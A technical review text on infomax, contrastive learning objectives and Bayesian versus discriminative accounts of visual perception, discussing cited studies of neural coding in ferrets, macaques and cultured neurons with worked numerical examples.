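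If the prior can match any distribution of codes, the divergence is zero and only the mutual information remains. If the prior makes the probability of x′ given x proportional to q(x′)e^{f(x,x′)}, the ELBO equals InfoNCE with unlimited candidates, up to a constant. For a deterministic encoder, the ELBO is also the exact log marginal likelihood. Aitchison and Ganev call this the Bayesian evidence, although the parameters stay fixed.

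The critic f therefore expresses an assumption about how the codes of two views are related. This may explain why flexible critics did badly. A very flexible critic can adapt to almost any scrambling of the codes, so it doesn't favour a simple arrangement. With a simple critic, scrambled codes have a larger divergence from the prior and a lower likelihood. The same kind of mismatch that kept likelihood from measuring parameter information improves the codes here.

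Aitchison and Ganev demonstrated this with a video of three bouncing balls. The usual critic, a product of the codes, failed to recover the balls' positions. A critic that decreased as the squared distance between the codes grew succeeded, because it built in the assumption that positions in successive frames are close. However, the model's decoder contains the true data distribution, which nobody knows, so the model can't generate new images and nobody can calculate its likelihood.

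Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, show when such codes recover the real causes of the data. They assume that the causes are spread evenly over a sphere and that each setting of the causes produces a different observation. The causes z′ of the second view have a probability density proportional to e^{κz·z′} given the causes z of the first, so z′ tends to lie near z. The critic is the dot product of the two codes, which have a fixed length.

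With unlimited candidates, minimising the loss then fits the model's distribution of partners to the true one. When the two distributions match, the dot product of any two codes is proportional to the dot product of their causes. Only rotations and reflections, combined with an overall scaling, preserve dot products in this way, so the codes are a rotated or reflected copy of the causes, up to scale.

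Independent outputs weren't enough to identify the sources in a normalising flow. The second view supplies some of the missing information, as the order of the samples did when Pearlmutter and Parra separated Gaussian signals. The rotation remains unknown because the assumed distribution is the same in every direction. When the causes lie in a box or follow certain other distributions, Zimmermann and colleagues leave only their order and signs undetermined.

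They report that the result held approximately in controlled experiments that broke some of the assumptions, but acknowledge that real data are unlikely to match the assumed distribution exactly. That distribution excludes causes that never change between the two views and causes that change completely. Maximising mutual information alone could not have given this result, because mutual information is the same for every invertible transformation of the causes.

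### Information about a category

A label can take the place of the second view. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, derive infomax from the ordinary training of a classifier. Let F be the category, Y the input, X the noisy activity of the last layer before the decision, and g(F|X) the probabilities that the network outputs. They define a Bayesian cost as the average divergence of these outputs from the true probabilities p(F|Y), and show that it has two parts:

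$$\text{cost} = \left[I(F;Y) - I(F;X)\right] + E_X\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p(F|X)\,\|\,g(F|X)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the information about the category that the network loses before the decision. The divergence measures how badly the decision stage uses the remaining information. I(F;Y) is fixed, so minimising the cost implies maximising I(F;X). With a very large training set, the cost equals the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for training classifiers, up to an additive constant.

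The neuron from the first example carries 0.311 of the 1 bit about whether the light is bright or dark, so even the best decoder has an average loss of 0.689 bits. Suppose a decoder correctly infers darkness from silence but gives bright a probability of 0.9 after a spike, when the true probability is 2/3. Its average loss is 0.218 bits higher. Better decoding can remove this extra loss, but reducing the other 0.689 bits requires a more informative neuron.

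Maximising information about the category determines what a learner should keep, but it doesn't by itself require the learner to discard anything. A noiseless invertible network loses no information about the category even before training. The arrangement of the activity matters because of noise and a limited decision stage.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal calculate that in wide networks, and more generally when noise is low, the activity should be most sensitive to changes in the input near the boundaries between categories, where noise is most likely to cause a mistake. The peak in sensitivity is usually close to the boundary but not exactly on it. Networks trained on handwritten digits showed roughly this pattern. People and other animals also tend to tell similar stimuli apart more easily near a category boundary, an effect called categorical perception. Laughlin's response curve, by contrast,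 was steepest where inputs were most common, because the aim there was to maximise information about the input itself.

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed, adds a reason to discard information. It minimises

$$I(Y;X) - \beta\,I(F;X)$$

so every bit kept about the input has to pay for itself in information about the category. Infomax for categories is the limit of large β, where the price of storage is negligible.

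### What recent methods keep

Several recent methods still start from infomax. *Establishing Deep InfoMax as an effective self-supervised learning methodology in materials informatics* (2024) applies the method to crystals, using a classifier to decide whether a code belongs to a given crystal. *Efficient Distribution Matching of Representations via Noise-Injected Deep InfoMax* (2024) adds noise to help give the codes a chosen distribution. The most informative codes are spread evenly, as in histogram equalisation.

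Contrastive methods also favour spread-out codes. With many candidates, a common form of the InfoNCE loss splits into one term that pulls the codes of related views together and another that maximises the overall entropy of the codes. The entropy term plays the same role as output entropy in Bell and Sejnowski's network. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) connects the two terms to H(X) − H(X|Y), which is large when codes vary widely between inputs but little for any one input.

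Measuring the information accurately seems to be less important. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoNCE isn't a valid estimator of mutual information, and modify it slightly to make a more accurate one. When they trained encoders with the new version, the codes were no better for later tasks. They conclude that contrastive learning benefits from learning the ratio p(x′|x)/p(x′) in a structured form. This ratio is how much more likely a particular partner x′ is given x than by chance. Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio, so two sets of codes can have the same mutual information but very different individual ratios.

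## Is the brain a nonlinear computer or an inference machine?

Under infomax, perception is signal processing, and each stage of the nervous system turns its input into a more informative output. In a generative model, neural activity explains the input by estimating its causes. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024) is a joint statement on the two views by 13 scientists, with roughly equal numbers from each camp.

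On the discriminative view, the visual system maps an image directly to what the animal needs to know, such as which object is present and where it is. A series of nonlinear steps removes irrelevant variation in position, size and lighting, and any knowledge about the world is implicit in the connections. This view fits the speed of vision, because people can classify a photograph in 150 to 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signals to travel back and forth between brain areas. When Peters and colleagues wrote, networks of this kind gave the best predictions of how visual neurons respond to new images.

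In the generative view, the brain has a model of how causes produce images, and it uses Bayes' theorem to infer the causes from an image. This requires knowing which causes are likely, because images are ambiguous. A real bear far away and a teddy bear close by, for example, can cast the same image on the retina. One advantage is that the parts of the model can change separately. Going outdoors changes which light sources are likely but not how light forms an image, so only the prior has to change.

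The disagreement is about whether the brain uses something like a prior and a likelihood to reach its answer, not about whether its networks have feedback. A feedforward network can compute a posterior, as the encoder of a variational autoencoder does approximately, and a discriminative network can contain loops.

### From Helmholtz to the free energy principle

The generative view goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who argued in the 1860s that perception is a kind of unconscious inference. He held that people see whatever objects would have to be present to produce the impression on their nerves.

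Predictive coding proposes how neural circuits could implement this idea. *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (Marino, 2020) traces the term to work on the retina in 1982. In the early 1990s the mathematician David Mumford extended the idea to the cortex, suggesting that higher areas send predictions down and lower areas send prediction errors up. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a network with this structure in 1999.

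A single cause is enough to show how it works. Suppose the prior for x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input y is Wx plus Gaussian noise of variance s. The network changes its estimate of x in the direction that makes x and y together more probable:

$$\Delta x \propto \frac{W(y - Wx)}{s} - x$$

The bracket is the prediction error, and the last term pulls the estimate back towards the prior mean. If W and s are both 1, the input is 2 and the estimate starts at 0, the initial error is 2. The estimate settles at the posterior mean of 1, where the error is 1 and balances the pull of the prior.

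A neuron's activity can mean different things in different versions of the theory. Shimazaki treats activity evoked by a stimulus as a sample of possible causes, whereas in Rao and Ballard's theory it represents the prediction error, so a test of one version isn't automatically a test of the other.

Karl Friston's free energy principle extends the same objective to behaviour. Variational free energy is the negative of the ELBO, and an organism can reduce it by adjusting the recognition model (perception), adjusting the parameters (learning) or changing the data (action). In Shimazaki's example, someone who sees only the spine of an unfamiliar object turns it over, sees a cover and recognises a book. Turning it over produces an input that the person's existing model can explain.

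### One learning rule, two descriptions

With a noiseless, invertible mapping, infomax is the same as maximum likelihood with a flat prior over activity. Other priors add one term. If π is the prior density of the activity X, then

$$E\left[\log p(Y|w)\right] = H(X) + E\left[\log \pi(X)\right] - H(Y)$$

The extra term favours activity levels that are likely under the prior. Shimazaki interprets its effect on the response curve as gain modulation, a change in how strongly the response depends on the input.

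For example, suppose the prior density of one neuron's activity falls off as e^(−λx). Apart from constants, the objective becomes H(X) − λE[X], which is infomax with a penalty of λ per unit of activity. The best response curve makes the responses exponentially distributed instead of uniform. The median input produces 0.69 times the average response, and the strongest 1% of inputs produce at least 4.6 times the average.

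An engineer would say that this neuron saves energy, while a statistician would say that it has a model in which strong causes are rare. Both descriptions predict the same responses, so we can't tell from recordings of the trained neuron which is right.

### Where the descriptions separate

The equivalence requires that there be no noise. In a noiseless, invertible network, each input has only one possible cause, so the posterior is a single point whatever the prior is. The prior affects which response curve the neuron learns, but once the curve is fixed, changing the prior doesn't change the response to a given input.

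With noise it can. If a cause has a Gaussian prior with mean m and variance v, and the input is the cause plus noise of variance s, the posterior mean is

$$m + \frac{v}{v+s}\,(y-m)$$

The fraction is the gain. When v and s are both 1, the gain is 0.5, so an input 2 units above the prior mean raises the estimate by 1. In a context where the cause varies more, with v equal to 4, the same input raises the estimate by 1.6. As the noise vanishes, the gain tends to 1 in every context. An inference machine should therefore depend most on context when its input is poor. Peters and colleagues point out that studies of rapid recognition mostly used clear, high-contrast pictures, for which the prior hardly matters, so the speed of recognition in those studies is weak evidence against inference.

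The two views also differ when there are more possible causes than inputs. Bruno Olshausen and David Field's sparse coding model of 1996 has far more latent variables than pixels, so many combinations of causes could explain each image. Evidence for one cause can then make another less likely. Suppose a patch of wall looks dark if it is in shadow or has dark paint, and each of these has a probability of 10%. Seeing a dark patch raises the probability of shadow to 53%. Learning that the paint is dark brings it back to 10%, because the paint already explains the darkness. In a network, neurons representing similar features should therefore suppress each other. Peters and colleagues cite evidence for such suppression, but discriminative networks can also use inhibition between neighbours to keep responses within range.

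Feedback could supply a prior that changes with context. Shimazaki suggests that signals from higher areas carry the parameters that the brain adjusts for each scene. The timing of neural responses fits this suggestion. Shimazaki describes experiments in which Victor Lamme and colleagues showed monkeys a patch of short lines on a background of similar lines. In the primary visual cortex, cells that received input only from inside the patch began to respond after 30 to 40 milliseconds, and this early response was equally strong whether or not the background lines had the same orientation as the patch. From about 100 milliseconds, the cells responded more strongly if the orientations differed, which made the patch stand out.

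This late difference disappeared when the monkeys failed to report the patch, under anaesthesia, and after damage to higher visual areas. When experimenters used light to suppress the late response to whisker touches in mice, the mice reported fewer touches.

Late activity therefore contributes to perception, but these experiments don't show that it represents a prior. Peters and colleagues note that on the discriminative view, feedback could direct attention or carry teaching signals. Some late responses may not need feedback, since inhibition within an area can produce them for certain stimuli.

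### Can every network count as an inference machine?

In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) study a class of networks in which neural activity and changes in the connections minimise the same cost function. They prove that this function can be rewritten as the variational free energy of a generative model with hidden states and actions. According to their analysis, Hebbian learning with a delayed modulating signal, together with adjustable firing thresholds, is enough for Bayes-optimal inference and control.

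If one can redescribe a network as an inference machine without changing anything about it, the description might seem empty. A single neuron shows what is at stake. Suppose its output is 1/(1 + e^(−(y+b))), where b sets the threshold. This is exactly the posterior probability of a cause that raises the mean of y from 0 to 1, if y has Gaussian noise of variance 1 and

$$b = \log\frac{\text{prior probability}}{1-\text{prior probability}} - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

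A neuron with b = −2.7 therefore acts as if the cause were present 10% of the time. Every value of b corresponds to some prior, so we learn nothing from finding that prior about the world or how well the neuron is adapted to it.

The hypothesis becomes testable when it predicts how b should change. If an experimenter makes the cause present half the time, b should rise to −0.5 while the weight on y stays the same. If b doesn't change, or the weight changes instead, this neuron is not learning the prior that the description assigns to it.

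*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* applies this approach to neurons grown in a dish. The experimenters generated 32 on/off stimuli from two hidden sources. Each of the first 16 stimuli had a 75% chance of copying source 1 and a 25% chance of copying source 2, and these chances were reversed for the other 16. Some cells came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other. Drugs that changed the network's excitability disrupted this learning, as a wrong prior would. Independent component analysis can also separate mixed sources, so the cells' selectivity alone doesn't favour the free-energy principle. The drug result is more specific, though changing a network's excitability could disrupt many kinds of learning.

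The general principle is very hard to refute because variational free energy is defined for any generative model. Particular models built on it imply stronger claims. *Deep temporal models and active inference*, for example, compares its algorithm's message passing with known connections within and between cortical areas. Marino notes that when such a model fails, it is hard to tell whether the general theory or a particular design choice is at fault.

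### Spontaneous activity in ferrets

Neurons in the visual cortex are active even in complete darkness. If this spontaneous activity samples the prior and stimulus-evoked activity samples the posterior, the two should be related. For a correct model with exact inference, averaging the posterior over all data gives back the prior:

$$E_Y\left[p(x|Y,w)\right] = p(x|w)$$

In the lamp example, 80% of readings are high. Under a trained model with w = 0.6, the lamp has a 75% chance of being on after a high reading and no chance after a low one. The average over all readings is 60%, the same as the prior. Before training, with w = 0.5, the average was 53%.

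In 2011 Pietro Berkes, Gergő Orbán and colleagues tested this prediction in *Spontaneous Cortical Activity Reveals Hallmarks of an Optimal Internal Model of the Environment*. They recorded from the visual cortex of awake ferrets as they watched films or sat in the dark. The youngest animals were 29 or 30 days old and had just opened their eyes, and the oldest were 129 to 151 days old. Shimazaki reports that the divergence between average evoked activity and spontaneous activity fell with age. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* adds that the growing similarity was specific to natural scenes, as expected if the animals had learned the statistics of their surroundings.

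However, a population of neurons that ignored its input would pass the test perfectly, because its activity would be the same with and without a stimulus. This is the neural equivalent of posterior collapse. Peters and colleagues therefore describe the match as necessary but not sufficient for a good model.

Michael Okun and colleagues raised a different objection in *Population rate dynamics and multineuron firing patterns in sensory cortex* (2012). They studied which neurons fired together in anaesthetised rats and cats, and found that the patterns mostly reflected fluctuations in the overall firing rate. Suppose two unconnected neurons are silent during the same half of the time, and each has a 50% chance of firing in any interval during the other half. They fire together in 12.5% of all intervals, twice as often as if their active periods were unrelated. In simulations, networks with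 fixed random connections behaved much like the cortex. The ferret result might therefore mean only that the overall rate came to fluctuate in similar ways in darkness and during films. The result was specific to natural scenes, but that doesn't fully answer the objection, because different stimuli can also make the overall rate fluctuate differently.

Other explanations concern the circuit itself. *Spontaneous Neural Dynamics and Multi-scale Network Organization* describes recordings from the auditory cortex of rodents in which neurons responded in a similar sequence to tones, to natural sounds and during spontaneous bursts, whether the animals were awake or anaesthetised. The experimenters concluded that the circuit can produce only a limited set of patterns. Huys, Jirsa and colleagues (2016), in *Visually Evoked Spiking Evolves While Spontaneous Ongoing Dynamics Persist*, found that in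 ferrets spontaneous and visually evoked activity tend to return to the same stable state. A circuit can have such properties without having learned anything about the world, although learning could also produce them.

The finding may not hold generally either, since Shimazaki mentions a study of more than 10,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex that gave an opposing result. The idea remains in use. Asabuki and Clopath (2025), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity*, propose learning rules that would make spontaneous activity follow the statistics of experience. Such models show that a network could store a prior in this way. *Predictive learning rules generate a cortical-like replay of probabilistic sensory experiences* presents another such model, but acknowledges that how the cortex would do this is poorly understood.

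### What happens to redundancy during learning

A more direct test is to measure how learning a visual task changes the redundancy among sensory neurons, because the two views make opposite predictions. On the discriminative view, redundancy should fall, so that the neurons together carry more information about the stimulus. On the generative view, it should rise, because feedback about the likely answer reaches many neurons at once.

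Suppose two neurons each have an independent reading of a line's orientation, with an error variance of 1. For Gaussian errors, the Fisher information in a reading is one over this variance, so each neuron carries 1 unit and the pair carries 2. If the neurons exchange readings and both represent the average, the error variance falls to ½ and each carries 2 units. The pair still carries only 2, because both neurons now carry the same information. No information has been lost, but half of each neuron's information is redundant. Another part of the brain that can read only one of the neurons now gets 2 units instead of 1.

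Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, looked for this effect in two macaques. The monkeys watched flickering noise patterns for 1.6 seconds and then looked at one of two targets to report the dominant orientation. Each monkey did one task with horizontal and vertical patterns and another with the two diagonals. Over weeks of training, electrodes recorded neural activity in V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex. Sessions averaged 34 usable units in monkey R and 83 in monkey G. A unit is one neuron, or a few whose signals couldn't be separated.

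Liu and colleagues measured redundancy by comparing the Fisher information in the real responses with the information left after shuffling trials between neurons:

$$I_{\text{redundancy}} = I_{\text{shuffle}} - I_{\text{real}}$$

Shuffling keeps each neuron's own responses to a stimulus but removes any correlation between neurons. For the two averaging neurons, the shuffled information is 4, the real information is 2 and the redundancy is 2.

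Redundancy was near zero at the start of all four training periods and rose in every one. By the end, about half of each neuron's information was redundant. The table gives the correlations between redundancy and an index of how well the monkey had learned the task.

| Monkey and task | Sessions | Units analysed per session | Correlation of redundancy with learning | Redundancy late in training, compared with passive viewing |
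|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, horizontal and vertical | 23 | 17 | 0.74 | Higher |
| R, diagonals | 14 | 18 | 0.70 | No significant difference |
| G, diagonals | 48 | 44 | 0.61 | Higher |
| G, horizontal and vertical | 38 | 55 | 0.65 | Higher |

When the monkeys passively viewed similar patterns at the end of a session, without having to judge them, redundancy didn't consistently increase with learning. These were the same neurons on the same day, so a permanent change in the feedforward connections can't easily explain the difference between the task and passive viewing. But Liu and colleagues had less data from passive viewing, with only 20 to 100 repeats of each stimulus and none from the early sessions of monkey R's first task.

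The rise in redundancy didn't come from a loss of information. The shuffled information, which is the sum of what the neurons carry individually, rose with learning in all four periods, and the real information rose in three. Redundancy also grew within a trial in three of the four periods, as the generative view predicts. In the fourth, the researchers found by using shorter time bins that it rose only during the first 450 milliseconds. Less expectedly, the real information grew little or fell within late-training trials, perhaps because neurons respond less to a continuing stimulus.

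The result is strong evidence that task-related signals spread between sensory neurons, but weaker evidence that these signals are Bayesian beliefs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy might instead help other areas read the signal reliably or learn faster. They also cite a recurrent network designed to accumulate evidence, which redistributes information in a mathematically similar way. They prefer feedback from higher areas as the explanation because the effect depended on the task, but they recorded from a single area and didn't trace the source, so connections within V4 could also contribute.

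The results also call for caution because only two animals took part, and each had learned one of its two tasks before surgeons implanted the electrodes. Monkey G's strategy for the diagonals was closer to detecting one orientation than to comparing two. Ralf Haefner, a senior member of the team, also helped to develop the theory behind the prediction, so a replication by sceptics would be valuable.

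The finding is compatible with efficient coding in the retina and thalamus, because it concerns information about one learned choice, while most tests of efficient coding in those areas concern natural scenes. The passive-viewing result suggests that the cortex could keep a largely non-redundant feedforward code and add shared signals when a task requires them. In his later work, Barlow had already moved away from the idea that the goal of the cortex is to reduce redundancy.

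### Hybrids and deciding experiments

Peters and colleagues conclude that most of the usual evidence fits either view. For example, both discriminative and generative models learn features like those of visual neurons. Even the way the visual system fills in the hidden part of a partly covered object is ambiguous. Neurons in the primary visual cortex can respond to an edge that continues behind the cover, as expected if higher areas send them information about what is there. But a discriminative network with connections between edge detectors might fill in lines in the same way. The visual system also sometimes completes a shape by simple symmetry even when the viewer knows that the object looks different, which a system that used all its knowledge wouldn't do.

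Peters and colleagues suspect that the brain combines discriminative and generative processing. It might first guess the causes of an image in a fast feedforward pass, then refine the guess with a generative model if the image is unclear and there is time. Statisticians call the fast pass amortised inference, and the encoder of a variational autoencoder is an example. The brain would then look discriminative just after an image appears and generative later. Alternatively, early stages might summarise the image and later stages might do Bayesian inference on the summary. They doubt that the brain separates the two so neatly, since both kinds of processing may already occur in the primary visual cortex.

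To separate these possibilities, they recommend computer-generated scenes that are realistic but fully controlled. The experimenter could then change the prior, hide objects or introduce unfamiliar views, and compare all the models with people and monkeys on the same task. Ambiguous images and mental imagery should be especially informative because the input doesn't determine what the viewer sees. Recordings would need to cover at least two brain areas at once and be fast enough to follow the signals between them.

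They also suggest trying the tests on artificial networks first. If experimenters can't tell which of the networks they built have a generative model, the same methods are unlikely to settle the question for a brain.

### Efficient codes for a Bayesian observer

Efficient coding and Bayesian inference can also be two stages of one process, in which sensory neurons encode the stimulus efficiently and later areas interpret their responses. Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker developed this idea in *A Bayesian observer model constrained by efficient coding can explain 'anti-Bayesian' percepts* (2015). The distribution p(y) of natural stimuli then determines the response curve, through histogram equalisation, and is also the prior for interpreting the response.

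This solved a puzzle about perceived orientation. People tend to see a slightly tilted line as further from vertical than it is, whereas a Bayesian observer might be expected to see it as closer, because vertical and horizontal edges are the most common in natural scenes.

The explanation lies in the noise. Suppose the observer reports the posterior mean, and σ² is a small error variance measured in units of the stimulus. The average error in the estimate is approximately

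$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)} \;\text{ with constant noise,} \qquad -\sigma^2(y)\,\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)} \;\text{ with an efficient code.}$$

For the same error variance, constant noise and an efficient code bias the estimate by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a stimulus at 1 with an error variance of 0.04 appears on average at 0.96 with constant noise and at 1.04 with an efficient code. The efficient response curve is shallower for rare stimuli, so a given range of responses covers a wider range of stimuli on the rare side than on the common side. Averaging over that range moves the estimate away from common values by more than the prior moves it towards them. Noise in the stimulus before the neurons encode it pulls the estimate towards common values, as usual.

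With an efficient code, σ² is proportional to 1/p(y)², so the average error is also half the slope of σ². Researchers can therefore test the theory without measuring the prior, by comparing people's errors with how finely they can tell neighbouring stimuli apart. Wei and Stocker reported in 2017 that the predicted relation held for a range of perceptual judgements. This supports the combination of an efficient code and a prior, but behavioural evidence doesn't show where in the brain either one is.

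In other models, the sensory code changes with the observer's beliefs. In *Adaptive coding for dynamic sensory inference* (2018), Wiktor Młynarski and Ann Hermundstad calculated how a sensory system should balance the resources that precise signals require against errors in inference. The best code became more precise after the environment changed and less precise once the observer had worked out the new situation. An efficient sensory code may therefore need feedback from the areas that interpret it.

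*Bayesian efficient coding* makes the code's purpose explicit by adding a loss function that specifies how bad each possible posterior is. If the loss is the posterior's entropy, the best code is the infomax code. If the loss penalizes large errors especially heavily, the best code can be quite different, and removing correlations between neurons can worsen performance even when noise is low.
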